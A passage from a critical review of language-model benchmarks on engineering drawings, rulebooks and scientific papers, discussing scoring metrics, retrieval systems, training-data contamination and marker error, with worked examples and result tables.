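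Even with the whole rulebook in front of it, GPT-4o sometimes quoted a neighbouring rule, such as V.3.2.5 instead of V.3.2.4.

### What the metrics reward and miss

Word F1 compares the words in the answer with those in the key, ignoring order, punctuation and articles. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key and R is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the rule is "Tires must not be wider than 200 mm". An answer that leaves out "not" has P = 1 and R = 7/8, so it scores 0.93 although it reverses the requirement. "Maximum tire width is 200 mm" has the right meaning but scores 0.29. The low score is fair when the question asks for the exact text, but the high score is a problem for anyone who relies on the quotation.

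Rule F1 applies the same formula to lists of rule numbers. To make the key for "aerodynamic", a program collected the rules that contain the word, their sub-rules, and any other rules that these mention. This rewards thorough searching, but the key may omit a rule that limits the shape of a wing without using the word. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of DesignQA's authors, found another weakness. A model gets no credit for listing F.11.2.1.a, b and c when the key has only their parent, F.11.2.1.

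Doris and colleagues score part names by comparing letters, so a small spelling mistake lowers the score only slightly. But unrelated English words also share many letters. Calling the steering rack an "impact attenuator" (a crash absorber) scores about 0.5 by this measure. GPT-4o made this kind of error on the steering parts, and its average of 0.54 is hard to interpret because random pairs of words from the rulebook score 0.36.

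When yes/no questions are scored by accuracy, a model gets full credit for a correct answer reached for the wrong reason. Its score also depends on how many of the correct answers are "yes". For each of 20 dimension rules, the team made two drawings that comply and one that doesn't, and used each drawing twice. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 67%, about the same as GPT-4o with retrieved passages. All 40 questions that require measuring with a scale bar have the answer "yes". GPT-4 with retrieved passages scored zero on them, perhaps because it tends not to approve a design based on an estimated length.

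Three scores measure how similar each explanation is to one written by a person. BLEU counts shared words and word pairs, ROUGE measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and the third compares numerical representations of their meaning. On functional performance, Gemini 1.0 had the best BLEU and ROUGE scores but the worst accuracy, 44%. Doris and colleagues suspect that its similarity scores were higher because it wrote briefly, as the human authors did.

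Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *MechVQA*, a benchmark of mechanical drawings, when they used word overlap as a reward in training. The model's responses shrank from about 1,100 tokens to under 800, and this reward scheme produced the lowest final score of the four they compared.

### How 1,192 lookups can outweigh everything else

Retrieval questions make up 82% of DesignQA, and functional performance questions make up about 1%. Doris and colleagues report the subsets separately, but an average over all the questions would mostly measure how well a system finds a rule by its number. A text search does that almost perfectly, and the team wrote these questions with a program that had already matched every number to its rule.

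Averaging over all questions can greatly change how models rank. By that measure, the older GPT-4 with the whole rulebook would score 0.71 and GPT-4o with retrieved passages 0.27, even though GPT-4o did better on five of the six subsets, including both kinds of compliance check.

If each subset gets equal weight, the two tie at 0.54, but one functional-performance question then counts as much as 75 retrieval questions. GPT-4o's 0.94 on the functional-performance subset means 15 correct answers out of 16, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. With retrieved passages, Claude 3 Opus answered 14 correctly and GPT-4o 12. Doris and colleagues suggest that Claude may have had the stronger engineering background, but a difference of two questions is very weak evidence.

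Neither average reflects how often engineers do each task or what a mistake costs.

### One rulebook and the standards of industry

Doris and colleagues defend their choice of a student competition by arguing that students use the rulebook to build a car that races, and that companies rarely release equivalent design data. Formula 1's technical regulations are 178 pages long and have sections very similar to those in the student rulebook. Like many professional documents, the student rulebook numbers its rules in a hierarchy, defines terms in one place and uses them in another, and sets limits on dimensions and performance. The manually written questions came from a member of the racing team, an employee of the software company Autodesk, and academic researchers, and the other two parties usually reviewed each question.

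These are good reasons to think the tasks resemble professional ones. However, experts wrote and reviewed at most 259 of the questions, because a program generated the other 1,192. Doris and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how the results would change with a different document.

*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a question-answering system for the US manual on traffic signs and signals. The manual has 678 sections, 68 tables and 485 figures, and many answers require combining a figure with text from elsewhere. It also sorts its provisions into four levels: mandatory standards, guidance, options and supporting explanation. A model could find the right paragraph and still label a legal design non-compliant by treating a recommendation as a requirement.

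The Formula SAE rulebook has only a few figures and tables. The search program in the 2024 tests ignored the figures and treated the tables as ordinary text, so DesignQA provides little evidence of how well a model can read a standard whose figures contain part of the rule. DesignQA also supplies the applicable document, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose the right one.

### Does the score belong to the model or to the system around it?

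The search program in the 2024 tests used a common method called retrieval-augmented generation. It cut the rulebook into 250-token passages, turned each into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and picked the passages whose vectors were closest to the question's. This works poorly for "What does rule V.3.2.4 state?", because a rule number has almost no meaning to match.

Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues replaced this program with ColPali, which treats each page as an image and so preserves its headings, numbering and layout. ColPali divides the page into patches and represents each patch as a vector. If qᵢ is the vector of word i in the question and pⱼ that of patch j, the page's score is Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ), the sum of each word's best match anywhere on the page. The table shows the results for two models, including GPT-5-mini without any of the rulebook.

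| Subset | GPT-4o, old search | GPT-4o, ColPali | GPT-5-mini, no rulebook | GPT-5-mini, old search | GPT-5-mini, ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Compilation | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Definition | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Presence | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Dimension | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Functional performance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

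For retrieval, the search program matters far more than the model. With the old program, GPT-5-mini does slightly worse than GPT-4o, but with ColPali it does much better. Averaged over all the questions, switching to ColPali would raise GPT-5-mini's score from 0.23 to 0.90. Naming parts depends mainly on the model, which does almost as well without the rulebook.

The functional performance score was 12 out of 16 in all four set-ups with a search program. It rose to 15 only when GPT-5-mini reasoned for longer and received a detailed written description of each image. Longer reasoning without the description gave 13, so part of the difficulty seems to have been reading the charts and tables.

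Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report an overall improvement from 0.598 to 0.793. Each figure averages the best result in each subset, so the 0.598 combines several models and the 0.793 combines several versions of the new system. About two-thirds of the gain comes from retrieval. The team also built a program that selects one version for each subset. It selected the best version every time, but the team had designed it after seeing which versions did well. A second program, which selected a version separately for each question, averaged about 0.70, less than the 0.75 that the basic ColPali version reaches on its own.

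The comparison with supplying the whole rulebook is also incomplete. The new system matches or beats GPT-4o with the whole rulebook on nearly every subset, but it uses the newer model, which was not tested with the whole rulebook. When both set-ups use GPT-4o, supplying the whole rulebook remains clearly better for retrieval and for both compliance tasks.

Better retrieval doesn't necessarily lead to better compliance checks. Doris and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, passages guaranteed to contain relevant text. Its retrieval score rose from 0.11 to 0.70, but its accuracy on dimension questions rose only from 41% to 48%, still below chance. A stronger model might have made more use of the text.

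Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on tools in *AEC-Bench*, which has 196 tasks on construction documents from public projects. Agents built on four models worked at a computer terminal, with or without software that extracts the text, layout and cross-references of each drawing. The software raised the average score by 32 points on questions about construction details and by 19 points on finding the right sheet. As with the controller-design agents, these scores describe the whole system. A buyer may need that information, but the scores can't be used to compare two models that had different search tools.

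### Failures of seeing and failures of judgement

Models can often answer questions about a drawing from its printed text alone. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on counting bedrooms, toilets, doors and windows in 120 floor plans. Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall, gave the exact number of bedrooms on 89% of the plans and of toilets on 82%, but of doors on only 39% and of windows on 34%. Plans usually label rooms in words and show doors and windows only as symbols. Part of the gap may come from the counting rules, which count a double door as two doors and a French door as a window. An exact count is also harder when there are more objects.

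AEC-Bench has a clearer comparison, although it covers only 12 tasks. In one type of task, an agent looks for notes that point to the wrong element of a drawing. In two of these tasks, the text alone revealed the error, and the four models averaged 100%. In ten others, the agent had to follow the line from the note to the drawn object, and the average was 5%. The agents had often converted the pages to images and inspected them, so they had the evidence but couldn't interpret it.

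Large sheets create another problem, because a model's software may shrink the image until fine print disappears. *LED-BENCH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), has 377 questions on 107 complete sheets from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport. A panel of three LLM judges marks an answer correct only if all its essential content is right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, averaging 52.7% across the three fields.

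Li and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by the stage at which the model went wrong. Misreading text or symbols was the least common cause, at 12%. In 17% of cases, the model attached evidence to the wrong object. In 47%, it had the right objects but misunderstood how they were connected or arranged, and in the remaining 23% it failed to combine the evidence into a correct answer.

A second experiment suggests that misreading causes more than the 12% of errors that Li and colleagues attributed to it. When four models received the same sheets along with four enlarged, overlapping sections, their average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.3%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. The samples may not match exactly, but a model that can't make out a thin line may well appear to have misunderstood a connection.

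Models still have some difficulty when the drawings are smaller. MechVQA has 3,281 mechanical drawings and 20,778 question-answer pairs. Language models wrote many of the questions, and a vote among models decided many of the answers. The best general model, GLM-4.6V, scored 78.9%. It correctly answered 98% of the questions on text and tables but only 62% of those that require matching different views of the same object. Kou and colleagues also trained a small model on the benchmark's training questions. It scored 84.9% overall but only 64% on matching views.

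MechVQA's total score also has a weighting problem. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,413 questions, including 473 on reading dimensions and annotations but only 50 on matching views. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest total score of the commercial models, but it would fall behind Qwen3-VL-Plus and GPT-5 if the ten question types counted equally.

Failures of engineering judgement are harder to isolate, because a model's judgement can be tested only if it has read the evidence correctly. Doris and colleagues described 11 of GPT-4o's errors on the dimension questions. In five it misjudged a length from the scale bar, in two it didn't add or subtract the necessary dimensions, and in two it confused the parts that a dimension spanned. It also misread 0.9 as 9 once and consulted the wrong rule once. It didn't clearly misunderstand what a rule required in any of these cases.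 Its one error on functional performance was closer to poor judgement. It approved the car after comparing the drivers' heights with the requirement, but overlooked that the weights failed.

Agents showed weak judgement most clearly in AEC-Bench's submittal reviews, where they had to check documents proposing a contractor's choice of products against the drawings and specifications. The best score was 23.1 out of 100, even with the extra software, and agents tended to report many problems that weren't real. Mankodiya and colleagues note that professional reviewers also have to decide which discrepancies are worth raising, so the low scores may partly reflect disagreement with the person who prepared the answer key.

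### Reading a drawing and producing one

*CivilCADBench*, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) published in November, tests whether models that can read civil engineering drawings can also produce them. The best of seven models scored over 93% on the reading questions. Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, so a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of being right. The multiple-choice format may partly explain why this score is higher than the 52.7% on LED-BENCH, which requires a complete answer in the model's own words.

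In the reconstruction tasks, an agent receives a printed page and must rebuild the editable file behind it. The best model scored 91% for single pages but only 60% for assigning each line and label to the right layer. Layers are named groups, such as reinforcement or dimensions, that let an engineer select or change everything of one kind at once. A file with the wrong layers is therefore harder to edit, even if it looks perfect on paper. Layers aren't visible in a print, so the model has to infer the role of each line from what it depicts.

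In the 19 design tasks, the model must produce a new sheet from an existing one. For example, a concrete slab may widen from 325 to 350 centimetres, and the model has to work out which bar counts, lengths and table entries change. The best model got 48% of the changed values right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that how well a model reads drawings is a poor predictor of how well it produces them. Seven models and 19 tasks are a small sample for a claim about prediction, but the gap between 93% and 48% is large enough that a firm shouldn't rely on a reading score when it wants a model to revise drawings.

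## Do models read and reason, or recall what they were trained on?

A model that correctly answers a question about a research paper may have found the answer in the text, recalled it from training, or guessed it from what such papers usually report. The score is the same in each case, but a scientist who wants help with papers published last week needs a model that can read them. Some benchmark builders have tried to separate reading from recall by sorting questions into levels.

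### Three levels of questions about papers

*SciAssess* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2024) has 6,888 questions across 27 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and medicine, although Feng and colleagues listed only 1,579 for the suite. At the memorisation level, which has 43% of the questions, the model answers general science questions without a document. At the comprehension level, it finds information in a text, usually a paper. At the analysis level, which has 11% of the questions, it combines information from the text with its own knowledge.

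In the table-extraction tasks, the model has to collect data scattered through a paper. In one materials task, the model lists every alloy and how much of each element the alloy contains. Some compositions appear only in the alloy's name, so the model has to know that Fe30Co20Ni50 is 30% iron. The metric is recall, the share of the reference table that the model reproduces. A model that gets 15 of 18 reference values scores 83%, and it would still score 83% if it also listed an alloy that isn't in the paper, because recall alone doesn't penalize invented rows.

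In the molecule tasks, the model writes a structure in SMILES notation and earns partial credit for similarity to the correct one. In one task, the model is given a compound's label and writes the structure drawn beside it. In another, it is given a general formula with placeholders and fills in the groups of atoms.

The table shows the 2024 results for all 11 models, in per cent. All except o1-preview had instructions to reason step by step.

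| Model | Memorisation, multiple choice | Comprehension, multiple choice | Analysis, multiple choice | Comprehension, tables | Comprehension, molecule from label | Analysis, molecule from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 84.3 | 79.0 | 54.4 | 39.7 | 12.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 70.8 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 22.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.2 | 64.3 | 48.6 | 42.6 | 13.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.5 | 62.9 | 48.8 | 44.1 | 14.3 | 42.5 |
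| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 69.2 | 53.7 | 37.6 | 21.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.6 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 9.2 | 68.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.8 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 30.7 | 6.1 | 50.3 |
| Doubao | 62.2 | 55.6 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 56.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.9 | 48.8 | 31.0 | 29.4 | 2.1 | 57.6 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 61.2 | 65.2 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 13.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.1 | 37.7 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 2.3 | 52.3 |

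### Do the levels separate in the data?

Average multiple-choice accuracy falls from 69% on memorisation to 60% on comprehension and 43% on analysis, as expected from the names of the levels. But the levels also differ in how much of the evidence reaches the model. Software first converted each paper to plain text, which loses most of what a drawing contains. Many comprehension questions concern charts, and two of the three multiple-choice analysis tasks concern reaction diagrams. Two of the multiple-choice comprehension tasks need only text. In one, the model must find the blend ratio in a paper's best solar cell, and in the other, the highest temperature in an alloy's heat treatment. Eight of the 11 models did better on these than on memorisation.

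On the molecule tasks, every model scored far higher on analysis, where the formula is given as text, than on comprehension, where the structure is given as a drawing. This is the reverse of the expected order. Cai and colleagues attribute the low comprehension scores to the conversion software.

"Memorisation" is also a poor description of the chemistry questions at that level. Step-by-step reasoning should help little when a model only has to recall a fact, but it raised the average of the ten other models from 33% to 56% in chemistry, compared with 76% to 79% in biology. One sample question is about the number of lines in a radical's spectrum, which a chemist would normally work out.

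If the levels measured different abilities, the models should rank differently on each. The multiple-choice rankings for comprehension and analysis are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Within the analysis level, however, the multiple-choice and molecule rankings correlate at only 0.24. The molecule task has only 37 questions, so its ranking is noisy. Still, a question's format seems to affect the ranking more than its level does, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske warned about.

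A model could also answer some of the comprehension questions without reading the papers. The sample question for the molecule task asks for the structure of sumatriptan, a common migraine drug that a model may know from training. A sample chart question asks whether a system scored higher with or without its "graph encoder". Researchers rarely publish a component that makes their system worse, so "with" is a good guess. A simple check would be to repeat the questions without the papers, as Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues did with the racing rulebook, but Cai and colleagues don't report doing this.

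### Searching the training data for test items

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for benchmark text. Researchers can then remove the matching items and see whether the score on the remaining items is lower. Developers of leading models rarely release their training data, but outsiders can alter the items, for example by rewording them or changing the numbers, and see whether accuracy falls. They can also write new items from material that appeared after the model's training ended.

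Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SciLitLLM*, had part of their model's training data because they did that part of the training themselves. They trained Qwen2.5, a general model, further on 73,000 textbooks and 625,000 papers, along with general text. They then trained it to follow instructions and tested it on SciAssess. Eight of the ten authors had also worked on SciAssess.

Their overlap test, which OpenAI had used for GPT-4, takes three random strings of 50 characters from each test item. The item counts as contaminated if any of the three appears in the training texts. By this definition, 11.0% of SciAssess items matched the textbooks and 1.1% matched the papers.

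A stock phrase can be 50 characters long, so a match doesn't show that the model has seen the answer. The test can also miss real overlap. If a fraction p of an item's text appears word for word in the training data, the probability that at least one of three random strings matches is about 1 − (1 − p)³, or 27% when a tenth of the text is copied. The team also had a language model clean up the books and papers before training, so small corrections could prevent a match.

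The scores barely changed when Li and colleagues removed the matching items. The smaller model averaged 51.6% on both the full and the clean set, and the larger one rose from 59.0% to 59.8%. They conclude that contamination did not significantly affect performance.

This comparison is not very sensitive, because only about 12% of the items match. A model that scored ten points higher on the matching items than on the clean ones would gain only 1.2 points on the full set. In materials science, the smaller model fell from 52.5% on the full set to 50.7% on the clean set. If every item counts equally, it scored about 65% on the matching items, 14 points higher than on the clean ones. That gap could be chance, since the larger model shows the opposite pattern, and the matching items may also differ in difficulty. Reporting scores for the two groups separately would be more informative.

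The overlap test also covers only the books and papers that the team added. Nobody outside Qwen's developer knows how much of SciAssess was in the original training data, and several of the benchmark's tasks come from older public datasets.

Training on tasks similar to the benchmark's may have a larger effect, which a search for copied text can't detect. To teach the model to follow instructions, the team had GPT-4o write about 94,000 practice exercises, using a list of task types drawn partly from SciAssess. For the smaller model, adding these exercises to general instruction data raised its SciAssess score from 47.1% to 50.2%. Adding the training set of another benchmark, SciRIFF, raised its SciRIFF score by 5.5 points but slightly lowered its SciAssess score. Such training therefore seems to help mainly with similar tasks. The clearest case is the alloy table, where the 7-billion-parameter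 Qwen model scored 13.9% and SciLitLLM, at the same size, scored 40.6%.

Some of that gain is presumably real skill, since a materials scientist who needs such tables would be better off with the second model. But the gain is weaker evidence that the model understands scientific papers better in general.

### Predicting results instead of looking them up

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of known answers by testing prediction. Each item in its benchmark, BrainBench, contains an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and a version in which an expert has changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods. The task is to identify the original.

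On the 200 items written by experts, 15 language models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Human accuracy was 66.2% among the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise. The models were small by current standards, some with only seven billion parameters.

The models didn't explain their choices or even answer a question. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

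PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Suppose two abstracts of 250 tokens differ in a single word, and the model gives "increases" a probability of 0.3 and "decreases" 0.1. If the probabilities of all the other tokens are equal, the perplexity of the "decreases" version is only 0.4% higher, but the model still counts as choosing "increases".

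The models might have memorised the abstracts, so the BrainBench team compared each text's perplexity with how well zlib, a compression program, could shrink it. A text that the model predicts well but zlib compresses poorly has probably been memorised. The team found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts.

However, some of the models had public training data, and for those models the measure gave similar values whether or not an article was in the data. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model stores an article it has seen once as a general pattern. That may be right, but then this check can't rule out that a model had seen a particular abstract.

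Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints, than on later ones. A small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience, excluding preprints and the BrainBench articles, also beat the human experts.

The models were much less accurate when they saw only the sentences containing the changed result, so they must have used the background and methods too. We can't tell from this how they used them. They may have learned which results tend to follow from which experiments, or how neuroscientists usually build an abstract up to its finding. An edited passage may also fit the surrounding text slightly less well than the original.

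Different items were also hard for models and for people. The rank correlation between item difficulty for a model and for the experts averaged 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Part of this gap may arise because the team measured difficulty by average accuracy for people and by differences in perplexity for models. Luo and colleagues see the low correlation as an advantage, because a scientist and a model that make different mistakes could do better together. But it also suggests that the test measures different things in models and people, so the models' 18-point lead is poor evidence that they understand neuroscience better.

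BrainBench shows that a model can do well on results it has not seen, without any visible reasoning. But choosing between two stated outcomes is much easier than proposing one, and a model that picks the less surprising outcome will tend to miss surprising results, which are often the most important.

### Finding the evidence for a claim

In *Can AI Validate Science?*, Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the claims in a paper and link each one to its evidence. Their benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, uses 100 articles on AI from 2024, which they describe as later than the models' training data.

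Among six models, the best F1 score was 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence. GPT-4 Turbo found 69% of the evidence the annotators had marked, but about two-thirds of the passages it selected were not in the answer key.

Some of those passages may have been valid evidence. When different annotators labeled 30 of the papers again, the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 of 0.76 on claims and 0.66 on evidence, so we can hardly expect a model to score much higher. The paper's abstract mentions just over 300 claim–evidence pairs, or about three per paper, although annotators were told to mark every claim and most papers make more than three.

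Prompting also had a large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 174 pairs when it looked for evidence for all claims at once, and 639 when it took the claims one at a time. Despite the paper's title, the scores measure whether a model can locate evidence, not whether it can tell when the evidence is too weak for the claim.

### A ladder from basic knowledge to discovery

*HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) extended the idea of levels to the whole research process. Its 8,735 items cover six sciences and five levels: scientific literacy, transcribing and translating papers, answering questions about them, writing literature reviews, and scientific discovery. The best scores were 69% on literacy and 25% on discovery. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current AI works better as a store of knowledge than as an active research assistant.

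Scores at the intermediate levels don't decline steadily. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65% on literacy but 96% on English questions about the text of a paper, which are two levels higher. The literacy score may be lower partly because the "basic" questions come from SuperGPQA, which the benchmark's paper elsewhere describes as expert-level. Some of the questions about papers come from public datasets such as PubMedQA, so the model could have recalled some of the answers from training.

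The literacy and discovery levels also use different measures. The literacy level is multiple choice. The discovery level has only 74 tasks, and in each the model must write a program that analyses a dataset and meets set criteria. A program that doesn't run scores zero. A researcher has already chosen the problem, supplied the data and background, and solved it. The 25% therefore measures scientific programming more than discovery, and even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a model can identify a worthwhile research question.

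### New numbers for familiar problems

Another response to contamination is to generate new problems. The physics part of SciEval did this in 2023. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), formerly called EngChain, applied the idea to engineering and added a check on the model's working. Experts wrote 150 templates in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a program that draws physically realistic values, writes the question, and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity.

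The problem in one template is to find the volume of a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a tank that liquid flows through while a stirrer keeps it mixed. Because of the mixing, the reaction runs at the outlet's low concentration throughout the tank. The table shows a simple version of the calculation, for a reaction whose rate is proportional to concentration, with two sets of illustrative numbers.

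| Quantity | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 10 L/min | 6 L/min |
| Inlet concentration | 2 mol/L | 1.5 mol/L |
| Rate constant | 0.25 per minute | 0.12 per minute |
| Share to be converted | 80% | 60% |
| Feed rate = flow × inlet concentration | 20 mol/min | 9 mol/min |
| Outlet concentration = inlet × share left | 0.4 mol/L | 0.6 mol/L |
| Reaction rate = constant × outlet concentration | 0.1 mol/L per minute | 0.072 mol/L per minute |
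| Volume = feed rate × share converted ÷ reaction rate | 160 L | 75 L |

A model that has memorised "160 litres" fails the second version. A model that calculates the reaction rate from the inlet concentration gets 32 litres in the first version, and the intermediate values show where it went wrong.

Gull and colleagues call these intermediate values milestones. A program looks for each milestone in the model's response, and an LLM judge assesses any that the program can't find. A separate check recalculates the arithmetic the model wrote out. In the latest version of the study, 11 models each answered 15 versions of every template. The table shows results for six of the models, in per cent.

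| Model | Final answers correct | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Milestones reached | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 91.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 51.3 | 89.2 | 23.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 31.3 | 81.2 | 14.7 |

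The best models' scores on final answers are close to saturation. The number of templates a model solves in every version separates them better, and it also bears on recall. GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one version of 28% of the templates, although no model failed every version of more than five templates. A model that solves most versions of a problem evidently knows a method for it, so many of the failures must come from mistakes in carrying it out. Domain experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models found mostly calculation slips, although conceptual errors were more common on the harder problems.

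The milestone score is harder to interpret because it measures how closely a response follows the template's route. An engineer could combine the steps of the reactor problem into one formula and write down only "160 L", which is correct but reaches only one of the four milestones. The arithmetic flags also depend on how much working a model shows. The program could check about ten calculations per response from Qwen3 and about three from DeepSeek.

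The checks also do not establish that the reasoning was sound. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in responses with correct answers. The automatic checks flagged none of them, and four LLM judges each caught at most about a third.

Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from recalling the answer, but not the method. The experts based the templates on standard textbooks, as Kevian and colleagues did with many of the problems in ControlBench, and a model's training data may have included hundreds of worked reactor problems. No model's accuracy changed significantly when the team reworded a sample of the questions, which suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised the wording. However, the rewording didn't change the structure of the problems. In many templates, the sampled values can change which equation applies, so the model also has to choose a method, but the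 methods still come from the same textbooks.

In another experiment, the team supplied the governing equations with the questions. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, gained about seven points. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by less than five points, probably because they could already recall the equations. Engineers are expected to know standard equations, so it isn't a flaw that the test rewards recalling them. But a firm would learn little from these scores about how the models would handle a problem that no textbook covers.

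## Who marks the answers, and how often is the answer key wrong?

In EngTrace, the program that writes a question also computes its answer. Most suites depend on a reference answer that a person or a language model wrote, and on a human or automated marker to compare each response with it. The final percentage doesn't show whether a lost point was the tested model's mistake or the marker's.

### Matching numbers and following a marking guide

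Programs usually mark a numerical answer as right if it falls within a set tolerance of the key. The tolerance has to suit the quantity. A tolerance of 2% is reasonable for a pump's flow, but for a pH of 7.00 it accepts anything from 6.86 to 7.14, and the hydrogen ion concentration at 6.86 is 38% higher than at 7.00. Units can cause a program to reject a correct answer, as with the pump question.

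Right-or-wrong marking also treats a missing answer as a wrong one. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) has 1,116 science questions, and it counted two Claude models as incorrect on some questions about viruses and pathogens because safety filters had blocked their responses. This scoring is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to buy the product, but a blocked response isn't evidence about how much biochemistry the models know.

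EngiBench, the suite of 1,760 written engineering problems, uses this kind of marking for the first two of its three levels. Level 1 problems take a single step, such as finding the energy a drone uses when it runs at 200 watts for half an hour (200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules). Level 2 problems take several. In one, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, using 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. The model must decide whether an 8,000 mAh battery at 11.1 volts is enough. The answer is yes, because the trip takes 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours and the battery holds 88.8, but a model that confuses the units might still give the same answer.

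To find out why models fail at these levels, Zhou and colleagues rewrote each problem in three ways. One version changes the numbers and context, one supplies the relevant formulas and definitions, and one leaves only the mathematics. At Level 2, the small model Qwen2.5-7B's score fell 11.4% when the numbers and context changed. It rose 16.6% when the model had the formulas, and another 15.5% when only the mathematics remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score moved by 2.5% or less under the same changes. The small model's errors therefore came largely from missing knowledge and difficulty turning a description into equations, and less from calculation.

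Level 3 consists of 43 modelling-competition problems that have no single right answer. A typical task would be to design a delivery drone that balances range, payload and cost. The team started from nearly 1,000 competition questions and kept only those with an official rubric, or marking guide. The rubrics cover four abilities: extracting the relevant information, reasoning with engineering knowledge, weighing competing objectives and handling uncertainty. Language models applied the rubrics, and people then reviewed and adjusted every score.

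The best of the 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored about 7 out of 10, and the human solutions averaged 8.74. Those solutions came from prize-winning entries and, for the reworded problems, from top-performing students. Competition judges presumably chose the winners by much the same criteria, so 8.74 is probably well above what an ordinary engineer would score.

A response can earn rubric points for mentioning the right topics even if what it says about them is wrong. On one problem, Llama 4 scored zero on weighing objectives because it didn't analyze trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 scored 7.5 for a structured comparison, which seems fair. But a point for handling uncertainty might go to any drone design with a 20% battery reserve, whether or not 20% is enough for the local wind. Llama 4 did fairly well on the first two levels, so its low scores on Level 3 could mean that it has poor judgement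 or that it tends to omit things that earn points.

### Experts and software

Experts can recognise a good answer that no rubric anticipated, as the panel for ControlBench had to do with controller designs. They also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Let θ be a model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the marker accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that the marker accepts. The observed score is:

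r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

If an expert accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86.5%, and a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 44%. The marking errors lower the strong model's score, raise the weak one's, and shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 42.5. The true accuracy is θ = (r − α)/(s − α), where r is the observed score, s is the share of correct answers accepted, and α is the share of wrong answers accepted. Using this correction requires independent estimates of both error rates.

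If the marker's error rates are the same for every model, it still ranks the models correctly, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The ranking may be wrong if some models' answers fool the marker more easily. Suppose the marker accepts 95% of right answers and normally 10% of wrong ones, but one model writes so persuasively that the marker accepts 30% of its wrong answers. If that model's true accuracy is 70%, it scores 75.5%, while a plainer model with 75% accuracy scores 73.8%.

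Marking an answer by running it in engineering software removes the influence of style. FEABench (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this with finite-element software, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate quantities such as stress or temperature. Zhou and colleagues consider such tests effective for tasks with a clear answer or runnable output, but not for open-ended engineering problems.

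Simulation software can produce a result even when the problem is set up incorrectly. For example, a uniformly loaded beam whose ends merely rest on supports sags five times as far in the middle as the same beam with both ends clamped. The software can compute either case, so a language model that chooses the wrong supports gets a precise but wrong deflection. Comparing the result with a reference value catches this error only if whoever computed the reference chose the right supports. Even a correct simulation covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include, as with the design tasks in EngDesign and ControlHarbor.

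### Language models as markers

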